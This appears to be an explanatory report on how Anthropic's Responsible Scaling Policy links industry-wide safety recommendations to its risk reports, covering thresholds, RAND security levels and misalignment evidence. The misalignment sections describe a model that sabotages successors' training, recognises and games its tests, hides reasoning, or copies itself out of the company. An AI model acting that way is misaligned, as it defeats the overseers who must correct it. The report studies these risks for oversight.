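# How frontier AI developers link industry-wide safety recommendations to their internal risk assessments

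## What safety frameworks, risk reports and industry-wide recommendations are

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, publish two kinds of safety standard. A company plan lists the measures that a developer intends to take whatever its competitors do. An industry-wide recommendation describes what the developer thinks every frontier company should do, without promising to do it alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes both in the same policy and recommends more for the industry than it commits to doing alone. This report examines how the standards a company recommends for all developers affect its own decisions about risk.

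### The documents and their vocabulary

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three companies named the threats they were concerned about, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

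Safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability or use at which a developer should have stronger protections. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the point at which a model can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Companies tend to define thresholds in words rather than test scores, so someone has to judge from the test results whether a model has crossed one, and much of the later trouble with these policies came from that judgment.

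A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as securing the model's weights, monitoring its users, or delaying its release. For the weapons threshold above, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers, which are automatic filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content.

Developers report on their safety work in system cards and risk reports. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a single model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic (2026) noted that it had become hard to rule out confidently that the model had crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. A risk report is published at intervals and assesses the overall risk from a company's models together. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and has committed to publishing a new one every three to six months. Each must cover every publicly available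 model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company has to explain how the models' abilities, its threat models (the specific ways in which an AI system might cause harm) and its mitigations fit together, what level of risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it. A filter that protects the newest model but not an older one still on sale would be easy to miss in a series of system cards, but should be much harder to leave out of a risk report.

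The remaining two terms, absolute risk and marginal risk, are ways to count risk when several companies sell similar products. Absolute risk is the risk that a company's systems pose after mitigations, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk those systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's model, if it were the only one of its kind, would have a 1% chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, which is its absolute risk. Suppose also that rival models already bring the yearly chance to 3%, and that this model raises the total only to 3.2%, because most attackers who would use it could have used a rival's. Its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

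A model's absolute risk and its marginal risk can support opposite decisions, even when both figures are correct. When many developers are competing, each might truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk rises. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging in its risk reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

### RAND's five security levels

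Protecting a model's weights from theft is a mitigation with its own scale. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class, which is the protection a system needs to hold off those attackers.

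| Level | Attacks that the system can likely thwart | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; two independent security layers |
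| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 has also done everything at SL1 to SL3. Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard. It wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the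 national security community. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation.

### If-then commitments, 2023 to 2025

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, came up with the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic credited the center when it became the first major AI company to publish such a policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy had to set rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Nobody knew when a model would be able to help with a bioweapon, but a company could say in advance what it would do when that happened. The rules therefore took the form "if a model can do X, then we must have Y in place."

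Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems with very basic abilities, and Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a chess-playing bot as the example. ASL-2 and ASL-3 came with detailed requirements. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it better understood the models that would need them. At first an ASL could refer to a model as well as to its safeguards, but since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards. RAND's levels are a separate scale, so ASL-4 is not the same as SL4, though the two are similar on security for model weights.

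The conditional form had force because of what a developer had to do if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) describes perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy as a commitment to pause the scaling of models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The headline commitment was about absolute risk and made no allowance for what rivals might be doing. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that a footnote contained an exception from the start and that later versions widened it.

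Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes the original aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Missing a public standard would embarrass a company, which would push its staff to get the safeguards built. Governments could more easily require practices that several companies had already adopted. Tests tied to specific threats would help people agree on how dangerous the models had become. He says a voluntary halt to AI development was never a core goal, but accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression that it had bound itself to one.

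OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to produce similar frameworks. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, including those of Meta, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

The method worked at least once at Anthropic. The ASL-3 rules required strong resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, for requests related to chemical or biological weapons. Meeting that goal meant building classifiers, running them in every product, persuading the partners who resell the models to do the same, and handling complaints about false alarms. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have reached that level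 of robustness without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure the goal was worth all that effort.

### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It first explained that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, with biology as its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. But it could not give governments and competitors a convincing case that they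 should act too, and the original plan had depended on doing so.

Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate a response by the time models reached the higher thresholds. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction at the US federal level.

The higher levels of the old policy were also hard to meet. People generally understood them to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, and Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models reaching that point within two years. He saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. This affected the risk assessments too, because Anthropic would have to slow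 down or stop under its own policy if it declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed. He does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders have no easy way to check that, and he had been pushing for the policy change for about a year. Still, the pressure is awkward for an insider to admit, and the same incentive would exist at any company with a rule of this kind.

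The first reason that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted together, but no one gains much by acting alone. It argues that what matters to society is the total risk from AI, which depends on many developers. If one careful developer paused to build better safeguards and the others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would fall behind, losing its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and its influence over how the technology turns out. The world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had never paused. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

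The argument against pausing alone depends on three assumptions. The first is that rivals are close enough behind to take the lead if a developer pauses. Anthropic accepts this condition, and keeps a commitment to delay if it is clearly ahead. The second is that the developer's presence at the frontier does more good than harm, which any company will find easy to believe about itself. The third is that a pause would not prompt others to act. Karnofsky expects that it would not. He argues that while the evidence of danger is ambiguous, a company that paused alone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, think a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted others to act, though they also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

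Karnofsky thought the old table of thresholds and safeguards served too many purposes. It described what safe development would require, provided the framework for Anthropic's public risk assessments, and set the company's own engineering goals. A standard strict enough for the first purpose could be unachievable as an engineering goal. Version 3.0 separates these purposes. The industry-wide recommendations describe measures that would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer adopted them. Risk reports describe how much risk there is. A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding goals that the company thinks it can reach and will publicly grade itself on.

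Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide recommendations differ most clearly on security. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new kinds of biological weapon, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, while its industry-wide recommendation would probably mean security of about SL4. Anthropic writes of its recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations also no longer list fixed controls for each future level, an approach the company had come to think too rigid. Under them, a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that its models will not make a given catastrophe significantly more likely, and may choose how to achieve this. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for protections already in use.

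In every risk report, Anthropic must discuss, for each threat, whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether its mitigations meet the standard they set. If the mitigations fall short, Anthropic may continue in most circumstances, provided that it reports the gap and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

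## How Anthropic pairs each risk threshold with a company plan and an industry-wide recommendation

The first section of Anthropic's RSP centres on a three-column table. The left column describes a risk threshold, the middle gives Anthropic's own plan for models that cross it, and the right gives the recommendation for every frontier developer. The table has four rows in the current version of the policy, 3.4. Anthropic says the middle column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy. It calls the right column the "north star" for its planning and public policy work.

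All four rows concern catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This narrow definition may explain why the table omits some familiar dangers. Before version 3.0, the policy also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic was still assessing whether to add cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that the company didn't explain why it dropped all three, and guess that it now considers them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wonders whether Anthropic dropped cyberattacks because its models would pass every test, and notes that OpenAI and Google still treat them as a core category.

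| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should argue | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons: AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections, or better | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without guarantees |
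| Novel weapons: AI can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same, for well-resourced groups too; probably needs SL4 security | It does not say |
| Misaligned AI: heavily used AI could plausibly commit sabotage that leads to a catastrophe | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Its AI systems will not commit such sabotage | Yes, without guarantees |

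### Non-novel chemical and biological weapons

The first row covers known kinds of weapons in the hands of people who could not otherwise make them. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as if they had crossed this threshold. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that the model might save even experts substantial time, and applied its full protections. Anthropic also explained that once those protections are in place, it may spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk.

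The company plan is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed, vetting for trusted customers who need an exemption from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights. Anthropic may change the details as long as the replacements are at least as robust.

Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require restricting what the model does or detecting misuse quickly, along with a strong case that jailbreakers cannot reliably get around these safeguards. The security requirement is modest, calling for precautions against opportunistic theft,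 such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation, which is unsurprising because it had been running the ASL-3 protections for nine months when it first published the recommendation. Some of its competitors would have to do much more to meet it. Mowshowitz observes that a developer that publishes its model weights could presumably never do so, since anyone can run a downloaded model without the filters. If governments enforced the recommendation, they would in effect ban the open release of any model above the threshold.

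In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations had bypassed its bioweapon classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filter off*. Outsiders can compare this lapse with the company plan because the plan names classifiers. It would be harder to compare it with the industry-wide recommendation, since a developer could argue that its contractors posed little danger.

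### Novel chemical and biological weapons

The second row covers the development of new weapons. Anthropic introduced its threshold for this row in February 2026 and changed it three months later. The original threshold was AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, for example a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use weapons with the potential to cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

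Since 26 May 2026, a model crosses the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing the agent to dispersing it, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have had to recruit. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, there are only hundreds of these specialists, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

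In its policy changelog, Anthropic says that this change "revises" the threshold to track the threat better, but in the Opus 4.8 system card it calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. In support, Anthropic says in the card that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. But that would be true of any change that made the threshold harder to cross. For the change to be only a clarification, any model that crossed the old threshold would also have to cross the new one. A model that doubled the speed of a team that already included a leading specialist would cross only the old one, because it would significantly help the team without substituting for anyone. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that it is uncertain how much its model could speed up people who already have the expertise.

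Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass and that this weakens the policy. He also objects to the assumption that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concludes that the revision makes the threshold harder to pass, and questions Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations with human experts. Anthropic had relied on automated tests because Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had already judged to be below the threshold. However, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on parts of two evaluations.

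"Strictly" goes a little too far, because the damage required has fallen from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, and the imagined team is now richer, so it needs less from the model. But the kind of help seems to matter most in practice. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold because of its limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Those are limits in expertise, and the critics are right that the threshold now requires more expertise from the model.

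The rewording also changed what the recommendation in the right-hand column covers, even though Anthropic did not edit that text, because the recommendation refers back to the kind of harm described in the left-hand column. A developer now reaches this threshold later, but then has to guard against a wider range of disasters.

The company plan and the recommendation are further apart here than in either of the other two rows. Under the recommendation, even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. That probably means SL4 security, whereas Anthropic's plan promises only ASL-3-strength protections. Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Williams and Freund note that SL4 corresponds to what the old policy called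 the ASL-4 security standard, so Anthropic now recommends to the industry what it once presented as its own future requirement.

The SL4 figure is conditional because the security a developer needs depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible regime that enforces the recommendations. If a major state joined such a regime, developers could worry less about theft by that state.

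In the other half of the company plan, Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, write policy proposals for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. In a June 2026 policy framework written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) called for investment that would make a biological attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Such measures would help even if the attackers used a competitor's model, which Anthropic's filters could not prevent, but they would not close the gap in Anthropic's own security.

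### Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

The third row covers danger from the AI itself when it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The row applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. A developer crosses the threshold when it becomes plausible that such a system could commit sabotage, deliberately or by accident, that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It may later apply to government use. The row was titled "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0.

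In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. The company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their output. It would consider it highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. A developer could therefore cross this threshold by reducing oversight of an existing model, without training a new one.

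Plausibility is a low bar, and in May 2026 Anthropic considered that the row applied to Opus 4.8 and some of its earlier models. The company plan is only for Anthropic to describe, in its risk reports, its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. If the plan is taken literally, a company could carry it out in full by reporting that its AI was dangerous.

The recommendation is much more demanding, because a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and can rest mostly on what the models are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence:

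- limits on what the models can access, with review of the code they write;
- tests showing that they cannot commit irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices;
- monitoring or restriction of how the company uses them internally;
- evidence that they have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users.

Mowshowitz thinks these would probably be strong if they were firm requirements, but he finds it hard to know what they mean as a forecast of what a good argument will contain. He also finds sabotage an odd focus compared with AI escaping human control. The February risk report partly addresses that concern, since its list of sabotage pathways includes a model copying itself out of the company or running inside it without permission.

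The fourth row concerns AI that can replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. The recommended arguments for this row have to cover attackers backed by leading states, company insiders, and the AI systems themselves.

### How far the wording commits Anthropic

Where Anthropic writes "we will" in the middle column, it commits to something under the policy, such as maintaining protections at least as robust as ASL-3. Anthropic can still change the policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. It must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. While a version is in force, the company must also report noteworthy departures from the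 mitigations it has described.

In the row on non-novel weapons, the phrase "expect to continuously meet" is a prediction that Anthropic will keep meeting the recommendation. Anthropic would not break the policy if this prediction were wrong, but if it noticed the failure, it would have to admit it in its next risk report.

A failure to meet the industry-wide recommendation is harder to notice for misaligned AI than for weapons. In the weapons row, Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting. This is an ordinary caveat in security, where companies have to patch new jailbreaks as people find them. In the misalignment row, the reason is that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognised its tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere, so Anthropic might not realise it had stopped meeting the recommendation.

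Anthropic does not predict whether it will meet the recommendation in the row on novel weapons. Mowshowitz infers that when the company does not mention expecting or aiming to meet a standard, it presumably does neither. He is probably right that Anthropic does not expect to meet this one, given Karnofsky's doubts about defending against state-backed attackers without a pause. It is less clear that Anthropic does not aim to, since it says it will strive to advance all of its recommendations, partly by setting an example. The policy does not oblige the company to reach SL4 when a model crosses this threshold, except in certain cases that depend on its competitors.

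For automated research, Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. It could do so even if every company, including Anthropic, fell well short of the recommendation.

### Why Anthropic replaced lists of controls with arguments

In each recommendation, Anthropic specifies whom or what a developer must guard against and what harm it must prevent. For the two weapons rows, Anthropic also specifies the routes to that harm, which are the use of products and the theft of weights. It then asks for "a strong argument" that the harm will not become significantly more likely or, for misaligned AI, that the sabotage will not happen. Where Anthropic mentions particular measures, it says the argument will "likely" require them.

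Anthropic's plans used to be much more specific. In October 2024, the company published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 security with 17 kinds of control, including planting fake model weights to catch intruders and having more than one person authorise access to the real ones. But that month's revision of the RSP made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive and replaced fixed tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was still far enough from a threshold. The company drew on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Version 3.0 extended this approach to the safeguards for all future levels of capability.

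The main reason was that Anthropic knew too little about what those safeguards should be. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations will make it safe. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that lists make sense when people understand fairly well what belongs on them. He thinks this is at least moderately true of ASL-3 and much less true of anything higher. He wanted recommendations that Anthropic could give governments if they suddenly became willing to act. The best he could offer was a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers must address certain topics but have some freedom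 in how they argue that risks are low.

Anthropic's push for ASL-3 security concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a good bet, but he also fears that the company neglected more routine improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. This is weaker evidence against lists than it seems, because Anthropic had already rewritten the ASL-3 standard around outcomes by then, and its staff still focused on a few controls.

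Asking for an argument has the clear advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer. When the evidence about a model's safety is ambiguous, as it has been in biology, the developer cannot argue strongly enough to meet the standard. Under a list of controls, it could meet the standard by installing them all. However, the recommendation applies only after a model crosses the threshold, and the burden of proof is less clear when deciding whether it has. The 2024 revision required an affirmative case that a model had not come too close to the threshold, while Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes it has crossed it. A developer could therefore use ambiguous evidence to avoid a recommendation that it would otherwise fail to meet. Anthropic was cautious when it turned on ASL-3, but the recommendations don't oblige other companies to do the same.

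### Who decides whether an argument is strong

Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, because one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". The policy doesn't quantify "significantly more likely" or define a strong argument. Suppose two companies both estimate that their models raise the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. One might call this a doubling and hold its model back, while the other calls it a tiny increase and releases. Both could sincerely claim to have followed the recommendation, and the less cautious company would reach the market first. If the recommendation were a list of controls, an outsider could at least check whether each company had installed them.

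Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic would presumably judge its own arguments, and even people who trust it to do so might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. He adds that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if the stakes are high enough. Until there is a process people can trust, he would prefer more concrete requirements. Karnofsky has more faith that if several companies publish risk reports, outsiders can see which are better, and the other companies will come under pressure to match them. He admits that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. Comparing reports also may not show whether even the most careful company is careful enough.

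Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which companies must submit risk analyses and which arguments are adequate. If countries do this through national laws, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, so that developers do not gravitate to the most lenient rules. One analysis could cover a broad group of models, and smaller developers should be spared unnecessary work. Until this oversight exists, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

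This would make AI regulation more like drug regulation, in which the company writes the case for its product and the regulator decides whether that case is good enough. An AI regulator would still have to rely on a science of evaluation that, by Anthropic's own account, cannot yet give decisive answers. But it could apply the same judgement to every developer, which would deal with the problem of the two imaginary companies above. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz sees a danger here too, because a government with an arbitrary veto over new models could use it as leverage over the companies.

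Voluntary review is closer to being in place. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and published a second version of its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. But a developer with a weak argument can decline to take part, and willing developers may struggle to find a suitable reviewer. Karnofsky explains that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company's work.

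## How a risk report checks a company against the recommendations

No outside body yet has the authority to decide whether a developer's safety argument is strong enough, so Anthropic makes the first judgement in its own risk reports. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long.

The format grew out of reports that dealt only with sabotage by AI. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report for Anthropic as practice for duties that the RSP might later impose. They concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached much the same conclusion about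 Claude Opus 4.6. The company had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed a threshold. It treated Opus 4.6 as if it had crossed the threshold and assessed only whether the risk was under control. The newer risk reports address both questions and also cover weapons and automated research.

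### Dates, models and threats

Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, the full 30 days before publication. Anthropic may add later news but does not promise to include all of it.

A report covers public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, these internal models include any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The misalignment section of the August report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model Anthropic has no plans to release. According to The Next Web, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release, so the company had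 less evidence about the stronger model.

Anthropic's reports come three to six months apart. Between them, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), for example, rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

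A risk report must explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assesses, which must include at least those in the RSP's table. It then sets out the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the mitigations in place, and how well they work. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy departures from the mitigations described in its previous report, reconsider its decisions to use new models internally, and list any goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it missed.

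### The evidence on misaligned AI

The February risk report reused the structure of the sabotage report, whose argument about Opus 4.6 had four parts. Anthropic first argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that pursued dangerous goals consistently across many situations. People had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of such goals, and researchers who deliberately trained misaligned models had found it hard to make the misalignment coherent or subtle. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score each automated training task from 0 to 100 on whether it might encourage a model to seek power or pursue broad goals in the outside world. No task that Opus 4.5 managed to grade scored above 18.

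The second part was that tests, monitoring and studies of the model's internal workings had found no evidence of such goals. The third was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that investigation. The last was that the model had limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to carry out complex long-term plans, which would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's existing security and monitoring.

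Anthropic did not think any one of the first three parts was enough on its own. It was less confident about context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues a dangerous goal only in a narrow range of situations, because testers might not have tried those situations. It also accepted that experience with older models is reassuring only while each new model is trained similarly to the last and is not dramatically more capable.

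These arguments fairly closely match the kinds of evidence the RSP recommends for misaligned AI. The overlap is unsurprising because Anthropic had been making this kind of argument since the pilot, four months before it published the recommendation.

By August the argument had grown to eight main claims. Anthropic separated the misalignment it knew about from the misalignment it might have missed, and argued that the expected harm from the known kind was low. It also relied more explicitly on containing the damage. For example, it claimed that it was "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had found.

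Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment of this hidden kind "very unlikely". It supports that conclusion with four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims are based on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to create misaligned models, its training methods, and its tests. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. If models could recognise when they were being tested, for instance, they might have misled Anthropic both in the latest tests and in its experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

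### Absolute risk and the two questions

After considering the evidence and mitigations, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains. The current RSP counts only the risk from the company's own systems, but the February report used a broader measure: the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If five similar companies each had a 0.1% chance per year of catastrophically losing control of an AI system, the risk for the industry would be about 0.5% per year. The broader measure is closer to the purpose of the recommendations because it shows whether a company's practices would be safe enough for everyone to copy.

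For each threat, Anthropic then considers the RSP's two questions: has it crossed the recommendation's threshold, and if so, does it meet the matching standard? In the February report, Anthropic makes this comparison in each of the four threat sections, under the heading "Connection to our recommendations for industry-wide safety". Each passage is at most about two pages long.

The overall ratings for the four threats were as follows.

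| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Non-novel weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Revised threshold not crossed, though models may help attackers significantly |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |

A risk rating doesn't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the developer can make the "strong argument" that the recommendations call for. A model can cross a threshold and still pose little risk if the safeguards are good, as Anthropic believed in February of its strongest models with respect to non-novel weapons. A developer might also believe that a risk is low without being able to make a strong argument for it.

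For misaligned AI, the threshold question is the easier one to answer, because sabotage only has to be plausible. The recommendation depends mostly on the second question, and therefore on how much confidence the arguments above deserve.

On **non-novel weapons**, the February report treated models under the ASL-3 protections separately from those under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Opus 4.6, in the ASL-3 group, had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable model in the ASL-2 group, and Anthropic considered it noticeably less capable in this area.

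Anthropic judged in February that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce **novel weapons**. This threat still had the highest rating of the four because Anthropic was so uncertain about it. The only mitigation the summary listed for it was continued monitoring of what the models could do.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in the August report that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the threshold. Under the wording that Anthropic replaced in May, which covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers, this would have come close to admitting that the models had crossed the threshold, although the old threshold also required the potential for greater damage. If Anthropic had found that its models had crossed it, the company would have had to discuss whether it met the recommended standard, which probably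 means SL4 security. Under the new wording, it could conclude that the models were below the threshold and leave out that discussion. The rewording therefore had a practical effect on the risk report, whether or not Anthropic meant it only as a clarification.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the report's conclusion on automated research. It agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

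### Weighing the benefits and approving the report

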